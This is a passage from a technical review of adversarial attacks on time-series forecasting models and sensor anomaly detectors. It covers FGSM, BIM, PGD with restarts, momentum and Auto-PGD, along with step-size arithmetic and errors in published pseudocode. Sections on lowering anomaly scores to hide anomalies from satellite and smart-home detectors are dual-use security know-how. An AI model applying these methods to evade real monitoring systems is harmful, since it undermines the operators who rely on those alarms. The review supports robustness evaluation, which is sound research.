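The LSTM was also much more robust than the CNN to targeted attacks. Heinrich and colleagues measure robustness with a score from 0 to 1 that combines two parts, one for the loss of accuracy and one for the forecast's movement towards the target. Doubling the RMSE or halving the distance to the target reduces the corresponding part to 0.37. The LSTM scored at least 0.86 for every target and the CNN at most 0.01. In one example, the LSTM's forecast closely followed the target only at an epsilon 20 times as large.

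These results don't show that LSTMs are more robust than CNNs, because the attack could change far more of the CNN's inputs. The LSTM received one wind speed per hour, while the CNN received a map of 8,500 wind speeds. The attack also left the LSTM's past power readings unchanged.

Heinrich and colleagues dropped the random start because it made no significant difference in preliminary tests. This fits the derivation, because they used true values as labels and, with clean errors of 5% to 13% of capacity, most windows start far from the minimum of the parabola.

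Govindarajulu and colleagues define their targets by the change they produce:

- A directional attack aims for y + α|y|, with α = +1 or −1. For a positive value, this means doubling it or reducing it to zero.
- An amplitude attack aims to keep the output within a threshold.
- A temporal attack does either of these, but only during a chosen period.

In tests on LSTMs that forecast Google's share price and a household's power use, the iterative attacks reached the amplitude targets, but FGSM pushed the forecasts past them. Under the linear approximation, only one shift closes the gap between forecast and target, but FGSM always uses the full epsilon. Suppose the forecast is 0.6, the target is 0.5 and the largest possible shift is 0.3. FGSM moves the forecast to 0.3, which is twice as far from the target as 0.6 was. An attack with small steps stops close to 0.5.

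Govindarajulu and colleagues also argue that targeted attacks are harder to detect. They compared the distributions of forecast errors with and without an attack, using a statistic that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For household power at ε = 0.1, the statistic was 1.0 under untargeted PGD and 0.12 under the amplitude attack. But an attack that changes the forecast less will score lower on any such measure, and a monitoring system can't calculate these errors until the true values arrive.

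Zhang and colleagues build targets by scaling the model's own forecast, flipping it, adding a drift or shifting it a few steps. These targets differ from the clean forecast, so the gradient doesn't vanish at the start. Changes to the whole forecast were easier to produce than changes to a short stretch. Beyond some epsilon, larger perbations brought the forecast no closer to the target and sometimes moved it further away. This reflects a limit of the search rather than greater robustness, as it did when FGSM weakened at large epsilon. *Fre-CW* (2025) instead uses a frequency-domain loss for targeted forecasting attacks.

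### Forecasters that predict a distribution

Some forecasting models output a probability distribution over future values instead of a single number. An attack on them needs a single quantity to raise or lower, such as the mean of the distribution. Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked such models forecasting electricity consumption, using one objective to make the model overestimate and another to make it underestimate. Both objectives fix the direction of the error in advance, as ADJM does.

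The difficulty is the gradient. These models estimate the mean by drawing random samples, and the attack has to know how the average of the samples changes with the input. According to Govindarajulu and colleagues, Dang-Nhu and colleagues used two standard estimators. Reparametrisation writes each sample as a fixed function of the input and some random noise, for example μ(x) + σ(x)·z, where z is the noise. The attack can then differentiate through the sample as usual. The score-function estimator uses the identity

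∇ E[h(Y)] = E[ h(Y) · ∇ log p(Y | x) ]

where h(Y) is the quantity under attack and p(Y | x) is the probability the model gives to outcome Y. It works even when the samples themselves aren't differentiable, but its estimates usually vary more from one set of samples to the next. That matters for sign attacks, because noise can reverse the sign of any small gradient.

### Raising or lowering an anomaly score

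Many anomaly detectors forecast the next readings or reconstruct the input window, then convert the error into an anomaly score. They raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An attack can raise the score of a normal window to cause a false alarm, or lower the score of an anomalous window to hide the anomaly. The FGSM formula for these two attacks differs only in the sign in front of ε, which is positive to raise the score and negative to lower it.

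For a reconstruction-based detector, the score is ‖f(x) − x‖², so the gradient has to include both occurrences of x. If the code treats the second x as a fixed label, the attack optimises something other than the score that triggers the alarm.

Raising an anomaly score should generally be easier than lowering it. Many detectors use the largest error across all sensors as the score, so one badly predicted sensor is enough to trigger an alarm, while hiding an anomaly requires every sensor's error to fall below the threshold. Lowering an error is also a targeted attack, and FGSM's single step can overshoot the target.

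In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo ran untargeted attacks on three detectors. They standardised each dataset to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and used ε = 0.1. PGD took 40 steps of size ε. They also ran transfer attacks from simpler substitute models. The table gives F1 scores for two of the detectors: MSCRED, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, and MTAD-GAT, a graph neural network that represents sensors as linked nodes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalies detected).

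| Detector and data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED, synthetic data | 0.890 | 0.493 | 0.492 | 0.655 |
| MTAD-GAT, Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| MTAD-GAT, soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| MTAD-GAT, server machines | 0.999 | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

PGD lowered the F1 score more than FGSM in every case, though on MSCRED the difference was negligible. The F1 scores don't show which kind of mistake the detectors made, and the paper's descriptions conflict. For the Mars rover data, the main text reports many false alarms, while the appendix reports missed anomalies. For MSCRED, the main text describes the attacked detector as flagging everything, but the precision and recall are both about 0.5. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, and since only 1.1% of this dataset is anomalous, its precision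 would be about 0.01.

The results for the third detector, CLMPPCA, are easier to interpret because they give the prediction error directly. The Korean Aerospace Research Institute was using this detector to monitor a satellite, and Tariq and colleagues tested it on ten of the satellite's subsystems. FGSM multiplied the error by 3 to 30, and PGD by 5 to 42. PGD produced a larger error than FGSM on all ten subsystems, by a factor of 1.15 to 2.3. PGD perturbations generated with a substitute model still multiplied the error by 2 to 26. The institute took the system offline while developers looked for defences.

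### Hiding anomalies from graph-based detectors

*Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment of GNN-Based Anomaly Detection in Smart Home Environments* (Hadji, 2026), a newer master's thesis, tests the opposite aim of hiding anomalies from the graph-based detectors MTAD-GAT and GDN. Both learned one person's normal activity in a smart home and then had to flag another person's activity. Without an attack, each detected 79% of the anomalous time steps, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. FGSM and a ten-step PGD then lowered the average forecast error over all sensors.

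At ε = 0.02 in normalised units, FGSM reduced GDN's detection rate to 62.1% and PGD reduced it to 55.4%. For MTAD-GAT, the rates were 63.8% and 58.9%. PGD was stronger at all five values of ε, but at ε = 0.001 its advantage was less than one percentage point, as expected from the curvature argument.

Both attacks probably understate how vulnerable the detectors, GDN and MTAD-GAT, are, because the attacks' loss doesn't match the detectors' scores. The attacks lower the average error over all sensors, but both detectors use the largest error, which can stay above the threshold even as the average falls. MTAD-GAT's score also includes a reconstruction error, which the attacks' loss omits, so its apparent advantage over GDN may partly reflect this mismatch.

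A third attack in the thesis supports this suspicion. BETA, which Xaviar and Ardakanian introduced in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), lowers the error of one sensor by changing only a few others that influence it. Hadji chose the sensor with the highest anomaly score and changed five others. At ε = 0.02, this reduced MTAD-GAT's detection rate by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for FGSM and 20.1 for PGD, both of which could change every sensor. Hadji attributes this result to the choice of influential sensors. But BETA also took ten steps while FGSM took one, and its loss was closer to the largest error that the detector uses. Running PGD on all sensors with BETA's loss would show how much of the effect comes from the loss alone.

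## The basic iterative method and its step size

The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces FGSM's single step with a series of smaller ones and computes a new gradient before each, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. How much this helps depends on the step size and the number of iterations. Most time-series studies have chosen values that allow little or no change of direction.

### The algorithm

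BIM starts from the original window, x′ = x, and repeats three operations I times:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current window x′.
2. Move every reading by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign: x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g).
3. Clip every reading to the range from x − ε to x + ε: x′ ← min(x + ε, max(x − ε, x′)).

The third operation projects the result onto the L∞ ball of radius ε. The ball is always centred on the original window, so no reading can change by more than ε in total, however many iterations the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues also clipped pixels to the valid range of 0 to 255. The equivalent for a sensor would be the range it can measure.

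With I = 1 and α = ε, BIM is FGSM.

The names of these attacks vary between papers and software. Image researchers often call BIM iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library that implements BIM as PGD without a random start. By that definition, Heinrich and colleagues' PGD attack on wind-power forecasts was BIM.

### An example with three iterations

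Take the earlier window of two sensors and three time steps again, with ε = 0.1. Let aₜ and bₜ be the changes to sensors A and B at time step t, and suppose the loss rises by

0.8a₁ − 0.5b₁ − 0.1a₂ + 0.3a₃ + 0.2b₃ + 3a₁a₂ + 2a₃b₂

The first five terms give the same starting gradients as before. The last two add curvature by linking pairs of readings. For example, the gradient for a₂ is −0.1 + 3a₁, so raising sensor A at time step 1 can reverse the best direction for sensor A at time step 2.

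The table shows BIM with α = 0.05. Each cell gives the gradient at the start of the iteration, then the total change at the end.

| Reading | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | FGSM's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.8, +0.05 | 0.65, +0.10 | 0.8, +0.10 | +0.1 |
| b₁ | −0.5, −0.05 | −0.5, −0.10 | −0.5, −0.10 | −0.1 |
| a₂ | −0.1, −0.05 | 0.05, 0 | 0.2, +0.05 | −0.1 |
| b₂ | 0, 0 | 0.1, +0.05 | 0.2, +0.10 | 0 |
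| a₃ | 0.3, +0.05 | 0.3, +0.10 | 0.4, +0.10 | +0.1 |
| b₃ | 0.2, +0.05 | 0.2, +0.10 | 0.2, +0.10 | +0.1 |

BIM first lowers a₂, then raises it once a₁ has changed. It does not change b₂ in the first iteration, when its gradient is zero, but raises it as soon as a₃ has changed. In the third iteration, clipping holds four readings at the boundary.

FGSM raises the loss by 0.16, less than the 0.19 that the linear approximation predicted, because it moves a₂ in the wrong direction and leaves b₂ unchanged. BIM raises it by 0.21. A fourth iteration would move a₂ to +0.1 and bring the total increase in loss to 0.22, the highest possible in this box.

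### The step ratio

Whether BIM has time for such corrections depends on the step ratio:

ρ = Iα/ε

The ratio ρ is the distance a reading could travel if every step went in the same direction, divided by the distance to the boundary. In the example, three iterations give ρ = 1.5. Stopping after one iteration (ρ = 0.5) would have raised the loss by only 0.09, and stopping after two (ρ = 1) by 0.19.

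If ρ is below 1, no reading can reach the boundary, and the attack effectively uses a smaller epsilon, ρε. Reporting the result under the nominal epsilon makes the model look more robust than it is.

If ρ is exactly 1, clipping never has any effect, and a reading reaches the boundary only if its gradient has the same sign in every iteration. If no reading's gradient changes sign, BIM ends at exactly the FGSM perturbation but computes I gradients instead of one.

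If ρ is above 1, the attack has some distance to spare. Suppose a reading moves a distance of qε in one direction before its gradient reverses for good. It then has to travel qε back to its original value and another ε to the opposite boundary, so it needs

ρ = 1 + 2q

A reading that reverses once needs at most ρ = 3, when it has already reached the wrong boundary (q = 1). Readings that reverse more than once can need more.

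By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 1 weakens the attack most when gradients reverse late. A reading whose gradient reverses after a tenth of the iterations gets 80% of the way to the correct boundary. If the gradient reverses halfway through, the reading ends at its original value, and if it reverses after nine tenths, the reading ends 0.8ε from that value in the wrong direction.

A high ratio doesn't guarantee a good search, because the steps can also be too coarse. If α = ε, BIM can only place each reading at −ε, 0 or +ε relative to its original value. Tariq, Le and Woo's PGD attack on anomaly detectors took 40 steps of this size, so ρ = 40.

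### Settings in published studies

The definition of BIM does not fix the ratio ρ. For example, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) requires only that α lie between 0 and ε. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one pixel level and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which they considered enough to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the computation manageable. This gives ρ = 1.25 for ε up to 16 pixel levels, and a value closer to 1 for larger ε.

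A ratio of exactly 1 became common through a different rule, α = ε/I, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) used in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. This rule keeps the perturbation inside the ball without clipping. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) still defines iterative FGSM this way. The documentation example for the attack library *Torchattacks* (2020) takes four steps of 1/255 with ε = 4/255, so anyone who copies it also gets ρ = 1.

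Two more studies applied these rules to sensor data. In *RES-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022) used α = ε/I to attack bearing-fault classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta (2024) adapted Kurakin and colleagues' formula to a step size of 0.01.

| Study | Data | α | I | ε | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | Images | 1 | 20 | 16 | 1.25 |
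| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 85 univariate datasets | Library default | Library default | 0.1 | Not stated |
| Mode and Hoque | Household power, share price | 0.001 | 200 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Gungor and colleagues | Bearing vibration | ε/I | Varies with α | Varies | 1 |
| Kundu and colleagues | Turbofan engines | 0.003 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Krishan and colleagues | Household power | 0.01 | 6–29 | 0.05–0.25 | 1.16–1.25 |
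| Krishan and colleagues | Hard disks | 0.01 | 304–1,104 | 3–11 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Su and colleagues | Transformers, electricity, traffic | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

The epsilons can't be compared between rows because the studies scale their data differently. Su and colleagues, for instance, allow each reading to change by 10% of its own value. The ratio can be compared because it has no units.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the default step size and number of iterations from CleverHans, another attack library, but didn't report the values. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists both as separate parameters alongside ε. If α and I stay at their defaults, doubling ε halves the ratio ρ.

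The two rows for Krishan and colleagues show that a rule for choosing the number of iterations can work poorly on data with a different scale. Their formula adds at most four iterations to the number needed to reach the boundary. That is a useful margin when the boundary is 20 steps away, but not when it is 300 or more steps away, as in the hard-disk experiment. There the attack used up to 1,104 gradient evaluations per window, but its steps could cover barely more than the distance to the boundary.

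In tests by Su and colleagues with ρ = 1, FGSM and BIM each raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, by 85.88% on road-traffic data. The two figures would match if the gradient signs hardly ever changed, in which case BIM's nine extra iterations gave it no advantage over FGSM. PGD raised the error by only 59.57%, because after a random start some readings have further to move to reach the perturbation limit.

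But ATSG, the one-step attack that maximises absolute error, raised the same squared error by 103.66% at the same epsilon, so FGSM and BIM hadn't found the worst case. More iterations might not have closed this gap. If the gradient signs stay constant all the way to a corner of the box, extra steps leave the input at that corner, and finding a better one requires a different loss or starting point.

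Su and colleagues also varied the number of iterations from 1 to 15. They probably set α = ε/I each time, because their own method came close to its peak with a single iteration, and one step of 0.01 would have covered only a tenth of the allowed distance. In that case, ρ stayed at 1 throughout the test. Su and colleagues, Mode and Hoque, and Krishan and colleagues report no test that varies ρ at a fixed ε, so it remains unknown how much BIM loses on these models at ρ = 1.

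### Mode and Hoque's regression study

The main early evidence that BIM outperforms FGSM on multivariate regression comes from Mode and Hoque's 2020 forecasting study. Its first dataset records one household's electricity use every minute from December 2006 to November 2010. Mode and Hoque resampled it to hourly values and trained their models on the first three years. The models predict active power from 14-hour windows of seven variables: active power, reactive power, voltage, current and three sub-meter readings. The second dataset covers five years of Google's share price, and each window contains 60 days of price and volume data.

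Mode and Hoque attacked a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU, each with three hidden layers. The table gives the percentage increase in RMSE over the clean error at ε = 0.2.

| Model | Power, FGSM | Power, BIM | Share price, FGSM | Share price, BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.9 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| LSTM | 12.3 | 22.9 | 12.9 | 27.2 |
| GRU | 11.0 | 21.7 | 13.1 | 28.9 |

BIM increased the error more than FGSM in all six cases, and on the LSTM and GRU the increase was roughly twice as large. Some individual forecasts changed by much more than these averages. For one hour, the CNN's forecast fell from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW under FGSM and 0.37 kW under BIM. For another, it rose from 4.51 kW to 5.24 kW under FGSM and 6.94 kW under BIM.

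The comparison is fair in that both attacks used the same epsilon, but BIM needed 200 times as many gradient evaluations. Mode and Hoque also observed that BIM's perturbed series stayed closer to the originals and called the attack stealthier. The step ratio could explain this, because at ρ = 1 every reading whose gradient changes sign ends short of the boundary, while FGSM uses the full 0.2. A higher ratio would probably make BIM stronger and easier to see.

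The transfer tests show that white-box FGSM missed more damaging perturbations inside the ball. On the share-price data, FGSM perturbations computed on the CNN raised the LSTM's RMSE by 16.9%, whereas those computed on the LSTM itself raised it by only 12.9%. The GRU shows the same pattern, with increases of 16.2% and 13.1%. An attack that uses a model's own gradients should do at least as much damage as a transferred perturbation of the same size, and BIM did so on every model.

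When Mode and Hoque increased ε, the error kept rising under BIM but rose little under FGSM. They don't say whether they also changed α or I. With the settings they report, no reading can move by more than 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, so raising ε above 0.2 would have no effect on BIM.

### A misprint that would disable the attack

The algorithm printed by Mode and Hoque contains an error. It correctly computes the gradient g at x′, but then sets x′ = x + α · sign(g), which starts from the original x and so discards all earlier steps. No reading could differ from its original value by more than α = 0.001, a two-hundredth of the change that FGSM makes.

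Their code almost certainly doesn't do this, because under the linear approximation such a small perturbation would raise the RMSE by a fraction of a percent, not by more than 20%. Gungor et al. and Krishan et al. print a similar update, whereas Ismail Fawaz et al. print the correct one. Krishan et al. can't have used the printed version, because it would give the same error at every ε from 0.01 upwards, but their BIM error on household power rises from 0.129 at ε = 0.05 to 0.458 at ε = 0.25.

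Anyone who implements BIM from one of these formulas would get a very weak attack and might conclude that the model is robust. They can catch the mistake by comparing the largest change in the perturbed window with ε. When ρ ≥ 1, at least some readings should normally change by ε or nearly ε.

### How the advantage grows with epsilon

Krishan and colleagues show most clearly how BIM and FGSM behave over a range of epsilons. They attacked two LSTMs. The first predicts household power from daily averages, and they scaled its data to a range of 0 to 1. The second predicts how many days a hard disk has left, and they scaled its data to a range of 0 to 255. The second is an encoder-decoder model, which reads one sequence and produces another.

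| Data | ε | RMSE, FGSM | RMSE, BIM | BIM ÷ FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.05 | 0.117 | 0.129 | 1.10 |
| Household power | 0.15 | 0.237 | 0.287 | 1.21 |
| Household power | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.458 | 1.22 |
| Hard disks | 3 | 0.124 | 0.134 | 1.08 |
| Hard disks | 7 | 0.215 | 0.251 | 1.16 |
| Hard disks | 11 | 0.298 | 0.361 | 1.21 |

BIM's relative advantage grows with ε, which fits the curvature argument. FGSM weakened at large ε on the engine-noise recordings of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, but it doesn't here. These LSTMs are apparently close enough to linear that a single step causes most of the damage.

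At ε = 0.2, FGSM raised the RMSE of the household-power LSTM by 298%, compared with 12.3% for Mode and Hoque's LSTM on the same source data. These percentages are weak evidence of which model is more robust, because one model uses daily values and the other hourly values, and a percentage increase depends heavily on the clean error.

### Momentum

BIM uses only the latest gradient, so one misleading gradient is enough to send a reading the wrong way. The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) of Dong and colleagues keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along its sign:

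mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ/‖gₖ‖₁

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(mₖ₊₁)

Here gₖ is the gradient at iteration k, and m starts at zero. Dividing by the L1 norm stops iterations with large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how much weight past gradients get. With μ = 0 the method is BIM, and with μ = 1 all past gradients keep their full weight.

Momentum smooths out brief reversals, but it also delays useful corrections. In the six-reading example, the normalised gradients for a₂ in the first two iterations are −0.053 and +0.028. With μ = 1 their sum is still negative, so momentum moves a₂ in the wrong direction a second time. After three iterations, the loss has risen by 0.19 with momentum and by 0.21 with plain BIM.

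On images, the main benefit of MI-FGSM is better transfer to other networks. When Dong and colleagues attacked the image classifier Inception v3 using its gradients, BIM and MI-FGSM succeeded every time and FGSM succeeded 72.3% of the time. When they applied the same perturbed images to a related network, Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for BIM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. They attribute BIM's poor transfer to overfitting the network that supplies the gradients.

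That pattern doesn't hold consistently in forecasting. In Mode and Hoque's study, BIM transferred better than FGSM in all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset. Su and colleagues found little benefit from momentum. On electricity data, perturbations transferred to other models raised the mean squared error by an average of 4.39% under FGSM, 3.72% under BIM and 4.14% under MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to BIM. On transformer data, the three increases were within 0.1 percentage points of one another.

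At ρ = 1, momentum may have made BIM behave more like FGSM by suppressing sign changes. In a white-box test on the electricity data, FGSM and MI-FGSM both raised the error of iTransformer, a transformer forecaster, by 8.7%, while BIM raised it by only 5.8%. This evidence is weak because Su and colleagues combined perturbations from overlapping windows in these tests, which can weaken an attack after it has finished.

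### Adaptive step sizes

Auto-PGD removes the need to choose a step size. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* because PGD's results depend heavily on its fixed step size and the loss often levels off after a few iterations. Because of this plateau, they consider the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

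Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to carry a reading across the whole box in one step. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also uses momentum, weighting the new step by 0.75 and the previous movement by 0.25. With a budget of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. The first 22 steps alone give a step ratio of 44, so the attack is never limited by how far it can move.

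Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. They tested them on 43 image classifiers trained to resist attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers, but the average gain was small. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with Auto-PGD and 54.84% with the best single version of PGD, which used momentum and steps of ε/4.

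Both momentum and adaptive steps are now used on time series. *ReLATE+* (2025) runs the momentum method and Auto-PGD, among other attacks, on 14 types of multivariate classifier. In forecasting, Su and colleagues include MI-FGSM among their 2026 baselines, but not Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD could also be used there, since it needs only a loss and a gradient. The only part with no direct equivalent in forecasting is the alternative loss that Croce and Hein propose, because it compares the scores of several classes and a forecasting model predicts numbers.

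Plain BIM can adopt two features of Auto-PGD with almost no extra computation. First, twelve steps of ε/4 can move a reading a total of 3ε, which is enough to reach the wrong boundary and still cross to the other one. Second, because every gradient evaluation already computes the loss, the attack can return the window with the highest loss instead of the last one.

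## Projected gradient descent, random starts and restarts

BIM always starts from the original window, so every run on the same model and window ends at the same point. If that point is a minor peak in the loss, more iterations will not move the attack away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the L∞ ball instead, and PGD with restarts makes several such runs and keeps the best result for each window. However, a random start puts many readings on the wrong side of their original values, and some time-series studies have used steps too small to move them across.

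### Starting from a random point

PGD first adds a separate random number, drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, to each reading in the window. It then takes the same steps as BIM. The ball stays centred on the original window, so the random change counts towards the limit of ε on each reading's total change.

PGD chooses its starting point at random, but its steps from there are as deterministic as BIM's. Kundu and colleagues contradict this when they say PGD is strong because it adds α randomly in each iteration.

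The table shows how a random start affects the total change to each reading in the six-reading example, again with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

| Reading | Random start | PGD, 3 iterations | PGD, 6 iterations | BIM, 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| b₁ | +0.03 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| a₂ | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| b₂ | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
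| a₃ | −0.09 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| b₃ | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Change in loss | −0.10 | +0.16 | +0.22 | +0.21 |

This start happens to lower the loss, and much of PGD's first three iterations goes to offsetting that drop. After six iterations, PGD reaches the highest loss in the box. An experimenter who stopped both attacks after three iterations would conclude that BIM was the better method, when PGD only needed more iterations.

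### A correct algorithm for restarts

PGD with restarts needs a number of restarts R as well as ε, α and the number of iterations I. For each window:

1. Record the loss on the original window as the best so far, with a perturbation of zero.
2. Draw a new starting perturbation δ, with every entry uniform between −ε and +ε.
3. Repeat I times: compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ, then set δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε).
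4. Compute the loss at x + δ. If it is higher than the best so far, save this loss and this δ.
5. Return to step 2 until R runs are complete, then output the saved perturbation.

Step 4 has to compare losses window by window. Suppose the first run produces errors of 10 and 20 cycles on two windows, and the second run produces 20 and 10. Keeping either whole run gives an RMSE of 15.8, but keeping the perturbation with the larger error for each window gives 20.

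Programs usually process windows in batches and average the loss over the batch before computing gradients. This doesn't affect step 3, because dividing a gradient by the batch size doesn't change its signs. In step 4, however, the program needs each window's loss separately.

The saved loss can never fall as R increases. If PGD with 30 restarts includes the single run reported as plain PGD, it must do at least as well as plain PGD on every window. Similarly, if one run starts from the original window, the result is at least as strong as BIM's with the same α and I.

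PGD with restarts needs I × R gradient evaluations per window, where I is the number of iterations and R the number of restarts, plus one forward pass per run to compute the final loss. With 100 iterations and 30 restarts, that is 3,000 gradient evaluations.

What this buys depends on how often a single run succeeds. Success could mean changing the predicted class or, in regression, pushing the error past a threshold such as 20 cycles. If one run succeeds with probability p, then R independent runs include at least one success with probability

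1 − (1 − p)^R

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes 5 runs when p = 0.5, 29 when p = 0.1 and 299 when p = 0.01. If p is zero, restarts don't help.

The formula applies to a single window, so using the average p across windows gives the wrong success rate. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of the windows and zero for the rest. With the average of 0.25, the formula gives a success rate of 94% after ten restarts, but the true rate is just under 50%. A success rate that stops rising as R grows may therefore mean that the remaining windows are robust, or that the attack can't find their weaknesses from any start.

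### The algorithm printed in RobustPdM

Kundu and colleagues publish an algorithm for PGD with restarts that would not carry out the attack. It closely resembles code in *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial by Zico Kolter and Aleksander Mądry, but leaves out part of the code that the attack needs.

The tutorial's code draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each input value, multiplies it by 2ε and subtracts ε, which gives a uniform number between −ε and +ε. Each iteration then computes the gradient, takes a sign step and clips the result. The algorithm in RobustPdM also multiplies by 2ε and subtracts ε, but it does this to the sensor readings themselves:

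X′ = X · 2ε − ε

The algorithm contains no random number. Its inner loop only clips X′ to the range from X − ε to X + ε, so the algorithm never takes a gradient step.

If readings are scaled to between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.3, a reading of 0.5 becomes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0, and clipping raises it to 0.2. Every other reading also ends exactly 0.3 below its original value, so the algorithm would produce the same perturbation for every model and on every restart.

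The part that should select the best run also has errors. It stores a gradient instead of the loss, uses an engine's remaining useful life as the initial best loss, and saves the original windows rather than the perturbed ones.

The code behind the published results must have differed from the printed pseudocode. If it had lowered every reading by 0.3, the choice of source model in a transfer attack would have made no difference. But PGD perturbations computed on the CNN gave the GRU an RMSE of 36.76, and those computed on the LSTM gave it 27.32. The mistakes were probably made in turning the code into pseudocode, as with the BIM formula printed by Mode and Hoque, but readers still cannot tell exactly what the attack did. Kundu and colleagues also give the number of restarts as 30 in most places, but as 20 for one set of plots and 100 for another, so the attack could have needed anywhere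 from 2,000 to 10,000 gradient evaluations per window.

### Why the step ratio matters more for PGD

A BIM run with ρ = 1 can just reach the boundary of the ball, but with a random start and the same ρ, many readings end up short of the boundary.

Consider a reading whose gradient stays positive throughout the attack, so that the best change is +ε. Its starting change is uniform between −ε and +ε, and the attack can raise it by at most ρε. For ρ up to 2, it reaches the boundary only if it starts within ρε of it, which has a probability of ρ/2. Otherwise it falls short, by an amount spread evenly between 0 and (2 − ρ)ε, or (1 − ρ/2)ε on average. Multiplying the probability of falling short by this average gives the mean shortfall:

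mean shortfall = ε(1 − ρ/2)²

mean final displacement = ε(ρ − ρ²/4)

Readings with negative gradients behave in the same way in the other direction.

| ρ | BIM, displacement | PGD, mean displacement | PGD, readings at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50ε | 0.44ε | 25% |
| 1 | ε | 0.75ε | 50% |
| 1.25 | ε | 0.86ε | 63% |
| 1.5 | ε | 0.94ε | 75% |
| 2 or more | ε | ε | 100% |

At ρ = 1, PGD therefore moves the input a quarter less than FGSM and BIM do. If the loss is close to linear, the first-order gain is also a quarter smaller. More iterations don't help under the rule α = ε/I, because ρ stays at 1.

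The share of readings at the ε boundary is a better check for this problem than the largest change, which was the check suggested for BIM. In a window of 1,120 readings, some will nearly always reach the boundary, so comparing the largest change with ε will not reveal the problem. A share near 50% suggests that the attack stopped too early.

Restarts increase the average displacement only slightly. At ρ = 1, the final displacement of a single reading has a standard deviation of 0.32ε. The average over 1,120 equally weighted readings has a standard deviation of 0.32ε/√1,120, or about 0.0096ε. The best of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean, so 30 restarts raise the average displacement from 0.75ε to about 0.77ε. Even 100,000 restarts would raise it only to about 0.79ε. To reach ε, every reading would have to start on the correct side of its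 original value, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹¹²⁰.

Restarts do better when only a few readings matter. In the earlier example of an 80-cycle window whose gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, 30 restarts would reach about 0.79ε. With five readings of constant sign, each start has a 1 in 32 chance of putting all five on the correct side, and at least one of 30 starts does so 61% of the time.

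If gradient signs stay constant, larger steps move readings further than restarts do, without extra computation. A single run with the settings of Kundu and colleagues (ε = 0.3, ρ = 1) moves readings by 0.225 on average. Using 30 restarts raises this average to about 0.231 but takes 30 times the computation. Doubling the step size to 0.006 raises it to the full 0.3 with the original 100 gradient evaluations.

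Mądry and colleagues allowed for this in 2017 when they tested image classifiers at different values of ε. They took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, giving ρ = 2.5, so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still have some movement left. A ρ of 2 is only just enough to reach it, and only if no gradient changes sign. A reading that first crosses to the wrong boundary and then has to return can need a ρ of up to 4, compared with 3 for BIM.

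Software settings give different values of ρ. The tutorial's code takes 20 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.1 by default, so ρ = 2. Torchattacks' PGD defaults are ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, so ρ = 2.5, but the usage example in its documentation halves the step size, which gives ρ = 1.25. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, uses 20 steps of 1/255 with ε = 4/255, so ρ = 5.

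### A test on published forecasting results

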